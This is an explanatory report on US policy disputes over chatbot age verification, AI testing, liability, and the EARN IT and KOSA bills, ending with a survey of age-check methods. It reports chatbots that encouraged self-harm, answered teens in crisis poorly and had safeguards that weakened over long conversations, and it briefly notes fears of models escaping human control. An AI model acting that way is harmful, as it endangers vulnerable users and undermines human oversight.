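# Age verification, privacy and open models: where child-protection and AI safety advocates disagree

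## The groups involved and what each wants regulated

Since 2025, child-protection groups and AI safety groups in the United States have campaigned together for laws on AI companies. The child-protection groups want to stop chatbots and other AI products from harming the children who already use them. The AI safety groups worry mainly about the most capable models, which they think could help someone build a biological weapon or could escape human control. Neither trusts the companies to regulate themselves, but they tend to want different things regulated. Many child-protection groups ask for age checks, filters on what users can see, and scanning of private messages for evidence of abuse, and civil-liberties groups oppose these measures. The AI safety groups also disagree among themselves about whether developers should publish powerful models for anyone to download.

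Many of these demands came up at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 16 September 2025, officially recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). The witnesses were three parents, a psychologist and a child-safety advocate. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after long involvement with chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16 after confiding in ChatGPT for months. A mother who testified as Jane Doe said a Character.AI chatbot had encouraged her son to cut himself.

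Garcia and Robbie Torney both wanted age checks and testing. Senator Katie Britt asked each witness to name one thing companies or Congress should do. Garcia said Congress should stop companies from releasing products before proper testing, make them publish their research, and require "proper age verification" so that nobody under 18 could use a chatbot. Torney, speaking for Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates media and technology for families, answered, "Robust age assurance and no AI companions for minors." In *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, Torney (2025) had also asked for mandatory safety testing, for liability when AI systems harm children, and for Congress to leave state AI laws alone.

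Age assurance means any method of establishing a user's age or age range. Age verification is the stricter kind, which confirms age from an identity document or an authoritative record. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates a lasting personal or emotional relationship with its user.

### Checking the user or testing the product

A legislature can require age checks or pre-release testing without requiring the other. Age checks restrict who can use a service, but the product itself may stay the same. Adults have to pass them too, because a service cannot identify children without assessing everyone. A testing law requires nothing of users. The company has to show before release that its chatbot will not, for example, coach a suicidal teenager. Such a law needs written standards, competent evaluators and an agency with the power to block a release.

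Age checks do not protect adult users. Raine told Britt that parental controls were the bare minimum, but that a chatbot should not talk to a 20-year-old that way either. One argument for keeping minors out is that it does not depend on the quality of safety tests. A test catches only the failures that the tester manages to provoke, and Torney told the senators that chatbots' safeguards weaken as conversations grow longer.

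Common Sense Media's evidence at the hearing could support either law. Its staff opened accounts as 14-year-olds and talked to Meta's chatbot about self-harm and suicide. The chatbot responded appropriately to the crisis in only about one conversation in five, even when the danger was explicit. One can conclude that Meta should not have released the product, or that children should not have had access to it.

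### Child-protection groups

Age assurance is one of Common Sense Media's main priorities. Danny Weiss, its chief advocacy officer, called it "the linchpin to most regulatory issues when it comes to kids" in *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, an article in the AI publication Transformer. Weiss also wanted testing like that required for children's car seats. The organisation had lobbied for a California bill, AB 1064, whose original version would have required safety audits of AI models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a narrower version in October 2025, saying it could lead to a total ban on minors' use of the products it covered.

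The organisation's policy report makes a more qualified case for age checks. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, write that companies could limit data collection and drop harmful design features for all users, and that some protections need no age assessment. They think age assurance has become more necessary because most companies resist making these changes. That makes it partly a second-best measure, and brings the report closer to the civil-liberties position than Weiss's word "linchpin" suggests. Their polling found that more than half of adults support age verification for AI, and more than six in ten support it for social media and online games.

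Other groups are less hesitant. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, which campaigns against sexual abuse and exploitation, backs the GUARD Act, a Senate bill that would require age verification for chatbots. *The GUARD Act Would Add Protections Desperately Needed for Children Using AI*, from the center, begins its argument with children who died after chatbots had, in its words, groomed and sexually abused them. *Model Legislation*, from the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative think tank, would also use age verification to keep children off AI companions entirely. It says it is nearly impossible for a parent to find and close every point of access. Jane Doe's testimony supports that claim, since her son got past the screen-time limits and parental controls the family had set.

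Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection software, focuses on child sexual abuse material (CSAM). AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with generative AI. Fairplay, which campaigns against commercial exploitation of children, focuses on the design features that keep a child talking to a chatbot and the data the company collects in the meantime. "Child protection" therefore covers at least three targets for a law (content, design features and data collection), and a group that cares most about one may be lukewarm about the others.

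### AI safety groups

AI safety groups usually want to regulate the model or the company that trains it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Our Priorities* recommends testing advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop chemical or biological weapons, and reporting duties for the largest models. These duties depend on what a model can do or how large it is, regardless of its users' ages.

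Encode, an advocacy group, sponsored SB 53, a California law that requires transparency about the risks of the most capable AI systems. Encode says in *Our values and priorities* that industry lobbied to remove third-party audits from that bill, so Encode lobbied to include them in an Illinois one. The Illinois law, SB 315, now requires outside audits of leading AI companies' safety practices. Encode's page also lists "Keep kids and families safe online" as a priority alongside preventing catastrophe, so by its own description Encode belongs to both the child-protection and AI safety camps.

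The Future of Life Institute, a think tank known for its warnings about advanced AI, has drafted a children's bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), as a model for state legislatures. A state agency would write the standards and assign each company an independent evaluator, whom the company could neither choose nor pay directly. The evaluator would test the company's chatbot in long conversations with simulated minors and try to break its safeguards. The company could not release the product without a certificate, and any substantive change to the model would require a new evaluation.

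The bill does not require companies to check anyone's age. It defines a "minor" as someone the company actually knows is under 18, for instance because the user has mentioned a birthday or a school year. Nobody has to show ID, but a 13-year-old who never mentions age would miss the protections that apply only to known minors, such as the ban on training models with their conversations. The evaluation would still protect that child because it applies to the product regardless of who uses it. The state agency could add further circumstances that count as knowledge, and depending on what it added, companies might end up estimating ages.

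AI safety groups have no common position on open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, which determine how it behaves, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The developer cannot recall the copies or make the people who run them keep its content filters or check their users' ages. Supporters value open weights because outsiders can study and adapt the models without a company's permission. Open weights also concern child-protection groups because people can modify image models to produce CSAM.

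### Civil-liberties groups

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights organisation, commented on a narrowed version of the GUARD Act. It calls the concerns about chatbots harming children real, but asks for targeted enforcement against bad actors and privacy laws that protect everybody. It objects to checks that tie a person's chatbot use to a real-world identity. It adds that parents who want their teenager to use a chatbot would face the same checks as everyone else, so both sides claim to speak for parents.

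EFF is also wary of how many services such laws could cover. In a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee about the SCREEN Act, an age-verification bill for sexual content, EFF (2026) argued that a single explicit item could require a service to check every user's age. The bill would cover Reddit, Discord and Bluesky as well as pornography sites.

Fight for the Future, a campaigning group, leads a coalition of more than 90 organisations against online ID checks. The group's *A Trojan Horse for Universal ID Checks* (2026) warns that governments would decide what is appropriate for each age and that online anonymity would end. The group expects self-censorship at best, and retaliation against dissenters at worst, if the state can connect what people read and write to their identity documents. The Center for Democracy and Technology is also in this camp. Kate Ruane, who directs its Free Expression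 Project, appeared with Common Sense Media's Amina Fazlullah and an advocate of age verification in Tech Policy Press' *What to Expect from US States on Child Online Safety in 2026*.

Both sides compare age verification to ID checks at bars. Fazlullah and colleagues note that teenagers have always got into bars with fake IDs and bouncers check IDs anyway, so an imperfect check may still be worth having. Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy* replies that a bouncer does not keep a precise record of every card. In the same article, EFF analyst Joe Mullin says, "There's no form of age verification that is not privacy invasive." Whether that is right depends on what a system reveals and stores, which varies considerably by method.

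Only the sender and recipient can read an end-to-end encrypted message, so the service that carries it cannot check it for CSAM. Checking the contents requires either weakening the encryption or having software inspect the material on the user's device before it is encrypted or sent, which is called client-side scanning. EFF has long opposed both.

| Organisations | What they would regulate | Main instruments | What they fear most |
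|---|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, National Center on Sexual Exploitation | The user's access, and what a product may say or show to a minor | Age assurance and limits for under-18s; Common Sense Media adds safety tests | Chatbots that groom children or encourage self-harm |
| Thorn | Content | Detection of CSAM | Abuse that nobody finds |
| Fairplay, EPIC | The product's design and its use of personal data | Liability, limits on data use, risk assessments | Products built for dependence and data collection |
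| Future of Life Institute, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation | The model and its developer | Testing, audits, reporting duties | Catastrophic misuse or loss of control |
| EFF, Fight for the Future | Companies' handling of everyone's data | Privacy law; EFF adds targeted enforcement | Surveillance, censorship and the end of anonymity |

### Where the camps overlap

The groups overlap more than the table suggests. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is a civil-liberties organisation, yet it drafted a chatbot bill with Fairplay and the Consumer Federation of America. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) defines a user as any natural person "regardless of age". It makes companies liable for injuries their chatbots cause, restricts advertising based on conversations, and requires a warrant before the government can obtain chat logs. Endorsers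 include the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the parents' group ParentsSOS and The Alliance for Secure AI. Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* reports that the bill has been introduced in seven states as well as in Congress.

This bill also depends on age, since it bans training on the chats of anyone the company "knows or should know" is under 18. That is a looser test than the Future of Life Institute's actual-knowledge standard, and a cautious company might respond by checking ages. In testimony on a Maryland chatbot bill, EPIC asked for testing requirements and warned that the bill as drafted might not survive a First Amendment challenge.

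Liability may have the widest support of any regulatory instrument. The bills from EPIC's group and the Future of Life Institute both classify chatbots as products and would hold a company responsible for injuries even if it had taken all reasonable care. Section 230, a US law, protects online services from most liability for what their users post, but it is unclear how far that protection extends to chatbots, which compose their own replies. Fazlullah and colleagues list Section 230 among the questions still open in the higher courts.

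Some groups also support each other's second choices. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act* (2026) lists Americans for Responsible Innovation, Encode and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation among the supporters of a bill that would require parental consent before a child opens a chatbot account. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee has considered a bill that combines age assurance with risk assessments and audits. Mothers Against Media Addiction supports that bill, and Encode wants it to be stronger.

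### What child-protection and AI safety groups offer each other

Child-protection groups bring families and public sympathy. Senator Richard Durbin told the September hearing that children's online safety had once united the Judiciary Committee, from its most conservative member to its most liberal, because "real people" had come to describe what happened to them. Transformer cites polling in which 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI harms ahead of growth in the technology sector. A question framed that way will get a lopsided answer, and the result doesn't show which law people want, but few other AI issues give legislators as much political cover. Weiss credits the focus on children with getting safety discussed at all in a debate about beating China.

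AI safety groups bring staff, money and technical knowledge. Rocco, in *Americans for Responsible Innovation Launches State-Level AI Advocacy Initiative*, announced a dozen new staff to work on AI policy across all 50 states, covering both risks to children and risks from the most advanced models. According to Future of Life Institute's *DeSantis Directs Florida Agencies to Partner with FLI* (2026), the institute is working with Florida on a public form for reporting AI harms and on training for crisis counsellors. A small parents' group could hardly do this alone. Common Sense Media needs such help much less, since it runs its own tests with Stanford researchers.

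How much the AI safety groups gain depends on what ends up in the shared bill. A ban on AI companions for minors does nothing about biological weapons. A testing requirement might help, as Weiss argues, though a test for grooming will not detect dangerous capabilities in biology. Independent evaluators and an agency that can stop a release could be useful for both kinds of risk. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, would rather start with general rules for the leading companies and address risks to children within them. Brundage worries about a patchwork of laws that each address a different risk in a different way.

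For now, both camps oppose preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* recounts two failed attempts in Congress to ban state AI laws before the White House proposed its own version. Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and the Young People's Alliance signed a joint letter defending the states' authority. However, Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes preemption only "until and unless" strong federal rules exist, and Encode takes a similar position. Common Sense Media, in its *Statement on New White House Legislative Recommendations on AI*, argues that federal law should set only a minimum, with states free to go further no matter what Congress passes. An offer of strict federal rules for the most capable models,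 in exchange for an end to state AI laws, could therefore appeal to some of these groups but not others.

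## What the EARN IT Act and KOSA fights left behind

Child-protection and civil-liberties groups developed many of the arguments they now use about AI while fighting over two internet bills, years before chatbots became an issue. The EARN IT Act, first introduced in the Senate in 2020, would have made it easier to sue or prosecute online services over CSAM. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), introduced in 2022, would give platforms a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent specified harms to minors. Opponents worried mainly that companies would go beyond what the bills required and give up encryption, check everyone's age and take down lawful posts to avoid lawsuits. The sponsors added clauses meant to prevent this, but many opponents did not believe the clauses would work.

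### How the EARN IT Act would have worked

Because of Section 230, a victim generally cannot sue an online service for carrying CSAM that a user uploaded, and a state prosecutor cannot charge the service under state law. Federal criminal law is an exception, so the Justice Department can already prosecute a company that knowingly distributes CSAM. Services must report the CSAM they find, but federal law does not require them to look for it.

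EARN IT would have removed platforms' Section 230 immunity for CSAM in victims' civil suits under federal law and in criminal and civil cases under state law. Critics worried most about state law because the federal crime requires knowledge, while a state could require only recklessness (disregarding an obvious risk) or perhaps negligence.

The legal standard for liability turned a bill about CSAM into a dispute about encryption. A company that offers end-to-end encrypted messaging cannot see what its users send, but it can be fairly sure that a few of them send CSAM. The company is safe if the law requires knowledge, because it does not know about any particular image, but if the law requires only recklessness, a victim's lawyer can argue that the company understood the risk and chose a design that kept it from looking. A jury might reject that argument, but the company would still have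 to plan for juries in 50 states, and the surest way to avoid the argument is to keep messages readable to the company.

The sponsors, led by Senators Lindsey Graham and Richard Blumenthal, changed the EARN IT Act considerably over three years. Under the March 2020 version, a company could keep, or "earn," its immunity by certifying that it followed best practices from a government commission chaired by the attorney general. William Barr, then attorney general, was campaigning publicly against end-to-end encryption, so critics assumed the best practices would exclude it. In July 2020 the Senate Judiciary Committee made the practices voluntary and removed the immunity outright. It also adopted an amendment from Senator Patrick Leahy under which a company would not become liable for offering end-to-end encryption, lacking the keys to a message or refusing to undermine its own security.

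The 2022 version gave encryption weaker protection. Under both it and the 2023 version, encryption could not be an "independent basis" for liability, but a court could consider it as evidence if the ordinary rules allowed. A victim could not have won by showing only that a service encrypted its messages, but could have presented the encryption alongside other evidence, such as a record of ignored complaints. The committee approved the bill all three times, but the full Senate never voted on it.

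Graham and Blumenthal replied that the bill did not ban encryption and that victims deserved their day in court. Blumenthal told the Washington Post in 2022 that a blanket exemption would let companies escape liability simply by encrypting. His worry was reasonable, but by raising it he conceded part of the critics' case, that a company's decision to encrypt could count against it. It is hard to see what wording would have satisfied both sides. A careless company could use encryption to avoid liability if courts had to ignore it, but letting courts consider it would give careful companies a reason to drop it.

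Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, and other critics thought the EARN IT Act might help defendants in CSAM cases. Companies that scan for CSAM do so voluntarily, so courts have generally treated the scan as a private search, which the Fourth Amendment doesn't restrict. If the threat of liability in effect forced companies to scan, a defendant could argue that the companies were acting for the government and ask a judge to exclude the evidence. No court has had to rule on this, because the bill never became law.

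### FOSTA as the precedent

Critics of both bills cite FOSTA, the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, which, unlike either bill, became law in 2018. It removed Section 230 protection against certain sex-trafficking claims. It also made it a federal crime to run an online service with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to ten years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases.

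Craigslist closed its personal ads within days of the Senate vote, before anyone could sue under the new law. It said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services. This is the best evidence for the critics' claim that companies respond to new liability by withdrawing lawful services along with harmful ones.

There was less evidence of benefits. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had charged the new crime only once in about three years, partly because they had succeeded with older laws on racketeering and money laundering. No victim had won damages under the new provision. The office also found that the market had scattered across more sites, some of them abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence.

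Danielle Blunt and Ariel Wolf, of the sex workers' collective Hacking//Hustling, published a survey in 2020 on how sex workers had fared after FOSTA. Nearly three quarters of the online respondents said their finances had become less stable, and about a third reported more violence from clients. The online sample was only about 100 people, who chose to take part. Federal agents had seized Backpage, the dominant site for sex workers' advertisements, under older laws a few days before FOSTA became law, so the survey cannot separate the effects of the seizure from those of FOSTA.

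Child-protection advocates can draw a different lesson. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against Reddit over sexual images of children on its forums. The court held that FOSTA's exception applied only if Reddit's own conduct had violated the trafficking law. To those who want victims to have a remedy, the ruling suggests that Congress made the exception too narrow. EARN IT would have created a broader one for CSAM.

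FOSTA is a closer precedent for EARN IT than for KOSA because EARN IT, like FOSTA, would have exposed companies to private lawsuits and state prosecutions. Since a 2024 revision, KOSA would let only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce its duty of care, through civil cases, which gives a company less reason to shut something down suddenly.

### KOSA's duty of care and the fear of attorneys general

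KOSA applies to social media, online video games, messaging sites and video streaming services. According to CT Mirror (2026), companies would have to "exercise reasonable care" in designing their platforms to reduce listed harms to minors, including some mental illnesses, addiction, and physical or sexual abuse. The bill would also give children and parents controls, such as turning off infinite scroll and autoplay and opting out of algorithmic recommendations.

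Suppose a recommendation system shows a 14-year-old more and more videos about dieting. KOSA's sponsors, Blumenthal and Senator Marsha Blackburn, would call that a design problem, because the company built a system that escalates. Critics reply that any harm comes from the videos, which are lawful speech, and that the company's easiest fix is to suppress the whole subject. A filter may be unable to tell a video that promotes an eating disorder from one made by someone recovering from it. Blumenthal insists that KOSA is "content neutral", and the bill does not require platforms to stop minors from deliberately searching for material, an exception that helps teenagers who already know what to look for.

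The fight became bitter over who would decide what counted as harm. Early versions of KOSA let state attorneys general enforce the duty of care. LGBTQ groups feared that a conservative attorney general would call material about gender identity a cause of anxiety or depression and sue platforms that showed it to teenagers. In November 2022, more than 90 groups warned Senate leaders that the bill would in effect instruct platforms to filter content (Verge report reproduced in techyes, *Kids online safety act parent advocates*, 2024). In a 2023 interview, Blackburn made the fear more credible by naming the protection of children from transgender influence as a priority and then bringing up KOSA. Her office said the two remarks were unrelated.

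In February 2024 the sponsors left enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC, removing that power from state attorneys general. The states could still enforce the provisions on safeguards for minors, disclosure and transparency, according to another reproduced Verge report, techyes' *Kids online safety act new senate support*. After this change, GLAAD, which had signed the 2022 letter, dropped its opposition, as did the Human Rights Campaign, the Trevor Project and several other LGBTQ groups.

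The sponsors revised the bill again when they reintroduced it in May 2025. EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act* describes a new provision intended to stop the government from enforcing the duty of care based on users' constitutionally protected speech. The provision directly addresses the fear of censorship, but a company that wants to avoid an investigation may still remove more content than the law requires.

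This remains EFF's main argument. EFF's *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026), a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, predicts that platforms would close forums where people help each other with addiction or eating disorders. EFF says the practical effect would be the same "whatever disclaimers and exceptions the bill includes". It also warns that state attorneys general would decide what is appropriate for teenagers, but doesn't mention the 2024 concession that moved enforcement of the duty of care to the FTC. If the warning refers to that duty, it is overstated, although the states would keep some power through the other provisions. The concession also helps only people who trust whoever runs the FTC.

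Similar reasoning applies to KOSA's effect on age checks. The bill states that it does not require age verification. EFF argues that platforms can only protect minors differently from adults if they know who the minors are, so they will feel pressure to verify or estimate ages. Press accounts sometimes blur the difference between that pressure and a legal requirement. Gizmodo's *Despite Critic’s Warnings, Kids Online Safety Act Advances to Senate*, for example, describes KOSA as requiring new rules on age verification. How far a company would go probably depends on how much a court would expect it to know about its users.

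### The Senate vote in 2024 and the failure in the House

In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 to pass KOSA in a package with a children's privacy bill. Ron Wyden, a Democrat, and Rand Paul and Mike Lee, Republicans, voted against it. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Kids Online Safety and Privacy Act Passes Senate* (2024), they objected mainly to the unintended consequences of policing speech online. Paul accepted that the sponsors wanted to protect children but called the bill a "Pandora's box of unintended consequences" in a speech printed in Congressional Record's *Eliminate Useless Reports Act of 2024* (2024).

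Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a version with a different duty of care that September. In December, Blackburn and Blumenthal were still pressing Republican leaders for a vote before the end of the year, according to *Senators Ramp up Pressure on House to Pass Online Safety, Privacy Package* (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, 2024). The bill expired at the end of that Congress without a vote in the full House.

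Gizmodo attributes KOSA's failure to concerns about free speech, while Axios' *Meta settlement highlights Congress deadlock on kids' online safety* (2026) reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, helped to derail the bill. Both accounts are plausible, since companies lobbying against a bill tend to use objections that legislators already find persuasive. This has been awkward for civil-liberties groups, which opposed KOSA alongside companies they criticise over privacy.

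### Two competing bills in 2026

The House started again in December 2025 with a version of KOSA that had no duty of care and would have overridden state laws on children's online safety. ParentsSOS objected to both changes. Joann Bogard, a member of the group, said in a statement after a House hearing that ParentsSOS would have to oppose the bill if the committee kept going in that direction (Connecticut Public, 2025).

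In March 2026 the committee combined 12 bills into the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act, or KIDS Act, and approved it on a party-line vote. Its Republican chairman, Brett Guthrie, then reached a compromise with the senior Democrat, Frank Pallone, that added privacy protections for minors and let states pass stricter laws. The full House passed the compromise bill on 29 June by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) reported the same count. The House used a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting, so the bill received 11 more votes than it needed.

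Roll Call reports that the House's late changes also removed a provision stating that nothing in the bill required companies to weaken security tools such as encryption. The removal does not order anyone to weaken encryption, but the bill would require parental controls for direct messages and policies against sexual exploitation. A messaging company could no longer cite the provision if someone argued that encryption interferes with either requirement. After the EARN IT fight, civil-liberties groups were bound to notice the change.

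On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee approved its own version of KOSA by voice vote, together with three AI bills: the CHATBOT Act on parental consent, the Youth AI Privacy Act on limiting the use of minors' data, and a bill ordering a study of AI toys. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* also records a 15–13 party-line vote for the SCREEN Act's age checks. The committee would have to repeat that vote to satisfy Senate attendance rules.

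| | Senate KOSA | House KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main obligation | Reasonable care in designing the platform | "Reasonable policies" on listed harms |
| Examples of harms | Eating disorders, depression, substance use, sexual abuse | Threats of violence, sexual exploitation, sale of drugs and alcohol |
| Online games | Within the duty of care | New parental controls, but outside the KOSA provisions according to Senator Maria Cantwell |
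| Stricter state laws | Allowed | Allowed since the June compromise |
| Chatbots | Left to separate bills | Parental controls, and disclosure that the user is talking to an AI |
| Age checks | No explicit requirement | Required for online pornography |

Blumenthal and Blackburn called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability" (Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act*, 2026). Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, complained that the House had replaced firm protections with studies (Senate Commerce Committee, *6.26.26 Presser Transcript Excerpts*, 2026). Guthrie described the bill as a milestone rather than a finish line.

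State attorneys general, whose powers frightened LGBTQ groups in 2022, are now among the Senate bill's most persistent supporters. In a letter summarised in Kelley Drye's *40 State AGs Urge Congress to Adopt Senate KOSA Bill*, they argued that many companies already have policies on the harms in the House's list, yet minors still suffer them. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that 44 attorneys general warned that the KIDS Act could limit the states' authority. Pallone says the compromise was written to preserve that authority, and Josh Golin, Fairplay's executive director, thinks both chambers now accept that states can enforce their own laws.

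It is unclear whether Meta's settlement with the states in August strengthened or weakened the case for a federal law. The $17 billion deal requires daily time limits, restrictions on night-time use and stronger parental controls for users under 18 on Facebook and Instagram. A Meta official told reporters that it would lead to "basically the same place" as KOSA. The attorneys general disagree. They argue, in the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Joins Bipartisan Effort Urging Congress* (2026), that the settlement binds one company for a limited time, whereas a duty of care would apply to all platforms and adapt as their features change.

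By early November 2026 neither bill had become law. *45 State and Territory Attorneys General Press Congress to Protect Kids Online* (Jeter, 2026) announced another letter asking congressional leaders to pass the Senate version of KOSA. The bill still needed a vote of the full Senate and then an agreement with the House, with only a short session left after the midterm elections. Both bills will expire in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass them by then.

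### Whether the old distrust affects AI bills

The same people and arguments have reappeared. Blumenthal co-wrote EARN IT and KOSA and is now a lead sponsor of the GUARD Act, the chatbot age-verification bill, with Josh Hawley, who also sponsored EARN IT in 2020. In its August letter, EFF opposes KOSA, the SCREEN Act and two chatbot bills for the same reasons. It argues that protections only for minors will lead companies to collect more data about everyone, and that privacy rules should cover all ages. The Center for Democracy and Technology, which led the 2022 letter against KOSA, also sent the committee a letter asking for limits on data collection.

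AI safety groups have partly joined this older alignment. Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode support the CHATBOT Act alongside the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, while EFF opposes it with arguments it also uses against KOSA. Americans for Responsible Innovation did not exist when Graham and Blumenthal introduced EARN IT, so it is unlikely to hold a grudge from that fight, but it may still gain opponents by supporting a bill that resembles KOSA.

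None of this proves lasting distrust. An organisation that believes age checks endanger privacy will oppose them in 2022 and in 2026 whether or not it trusts their sponsors. Joe Mullin, the EFF analyst, objects to the text of the KIDS Act because its rules on what platforms "know" about a user's age would push them to collect licences, passports and face scans. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a free-speech group, argues that the government should pursue the people who misuse a service instead of redesigning it. Neither argument depends on EARN IT, and EFF's August letter does not mention EARN IT or FOSTA.

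The coalitions are also weaker evidence than they look. More than 90 groups signed the 2022 letter against KOSA, and Fight for the Future now leads a coalition of more than 90 organisations against online ID checks. These may not be the same groups, and even a large overlap could reflect shared principles. Better evidence would be an organisation rejecting a bill that met its stated demands, or staff explaining that an earlier fight had made them unwilling to negotiate. The public statements on the 2026 bills contain little of either.

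There is better evidence that the groups can still work together. Several LGBTQ groups dropped their opposition to KOSA after the sponsors changed who would enforce it. EPIC wrote its chatbot liability bill with Fairplay, one of KOSA's main supporters, and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation endorsed the bill. In its letter, EFF calls the goals of many of the Senate bills laudable and praises the Youth AI Privacy Act's limits on what companies may do with chat logs, though it wants those limits for adults too.

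The most open distrust in 2026 is of technology companies and of legislators who seem to be helping them. At a National Center on Sexual Exploitation briefing, the law professor Mary Graw Leary said the House KIDS Act would give companies a shield in court against families' lawsuits. Senator Richard Blumenthal called the bill a gift to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in his office's *Blumenthal on Weak House KIDS Act*. Earlier in the year, Meta reportedly dropped its opposition to KOSA as part of a proposed deal to block state AI laws and make Apple's and Google's app stores responsible for age verification. Golin told Axios that Meta would accept a duty of care as long as it got its "pound of flesh in return".

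## How age checks work, how often they fail and what data they expose

Companies can check a user's age using a passport, a bank card, a phone's settings, a selfie or the way the person uses a chatbot. These methods differ in what data the user hands over, who sees it and how often the result is wrong. Methods that use less personal data tend to make more mistakes, and companies usually correct those mistakes by asking for something more revealing, such as an identity document. How much personal data a method exposes therefore depends partly on its error rate.

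The simplest way to check users' ages is to ask them. The US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act limits the data that companies may collect from children under 13, but according to Transformer, a company can generally rely on whatever age the user gives. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, no longer accepts self-declared ages from services that must keep children away from pornography. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) lists the methods Ofcom thinks can work, including photo ID, facial age estimation, and checks with a bank, card issuer or mobile operator.

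### Identity documents

A user typically photographs a passport or driving licence and then takes a live selfie. Software reads the date of birth and compares the two faces, which stops a teenager from using a parent's passport. A specialist contractor usually runs the check and sees the document, while the service that asked for it may learn only that the user is an adult. Persona, the contractor OpenAI uses for ChatGPT, needs to see the user's full name, date of birth and photograph. Users may cover the document's number, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. A good forgery can defeat the check, and so can an adult who completes it for a child.

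Document checks are fairly reliable for people who have ID. Transformer cites 2024 University of Maryland research that found 2.6 million Americans had no government ID and 34.5 million had none that was up to date. Young people and people of colour were more likely to lack up-to-date ID. If a law allowed only document checks, some adults could not use chatbots.

Storing identity documents also puts users' data at risk. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service popular with people who play video games, disclosed that attackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents. The attackers had compromised a customer-service contractor that held photographs users had sent in to appeal decisions about their age. Even if a company promises to delete documents promptly after its main age check, it can still accumulate copies through appeals, and the people most exposed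 are then adults whom the first check mistook for minors.

### Bank cards, bank accounts and phone contracts

Age inference means concluding that someone is an adult from a related fact, such as holding a credit card. The user might enter card details, or log in to a bank and let it confirm that the account holder is over 18. A mobile operator can do the same for a phone number. Some companies also check where else a person has used an email address, since one registered with a mortgage lender probably belongs to an adult.

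Credit card and mobile phone checks don't require a face scan or a passport, but a card or phone number still identifies its owner. Depending on how the check is set up, the bank or mobile operator may also learn that a customer is trying to open an age-restricted service. A child can borrow a parent's card or use a phone on a parent's contract, and an adult without a credit card needs another method.

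Australia's government funded a large trial of age assurance in 2025. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E*, the volume on inference, covers the risks of manipulated digital footprints and of companies collecting too much data. Reducing the first risk can increase the second, because a company that checks more sources to make a history harder to fake also learns more about everybody.

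### Signals from phones and app stores

Apple relies on a birth date that someone enters when setting up the device, and expects a parent to help if the user is a child. Google uses information it already holds. Both can then tell an app that the user is above the required age without passing on the birth date. California has passed a law based on this approach, and Meta wants Apple and Google to do the checking.

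This is better than separate checks by every app because fewer companies need a user's birth date. Transformer reports that both systems have worked well so far, but a child might persuade a parent to enter a false date or might buy a cheap second phone. A family tablet will presumably report the age of whoever set it up. If nobody verified the original date, the signal is only a self-declared age entered with a parent's involvement, though the apps that receive it may treat it as stronger evidence.

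### Facial age estimation

For facial estimation, the user takes a selfie or short video. Software finds the face, checks that it is a live person's face and not a photograph held up to the camera, and passes the image to a model trained on faces of known age, which estimates the user's age. The estimate does not require the person's identity, and the company can delete the image immediately.

Some products never send the image anywhere. The Swiss company Privately, for example, runs its model on the user's own phone. Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) found that most providers in the Australian trial either worked this way or kept images only while making the estimate, though this finding relies partly on the companies' own statements. However, Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* quotes a preliminary finding from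 the trial as a whole that some providers were building tools to let police, regulators or coroners retrace how a person had proved their age, which would require keeping records that the age check itself does not need.

Age estimates are imprecise, so services set a "challenge age" above the legal limit. If the limit is 18 and the challenge age is 25, anyone who looks younger than 25 has to prove their age in another way. A higher challenge age stops more minors but also makes more adults go through this extra check.

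#### What NIST measured

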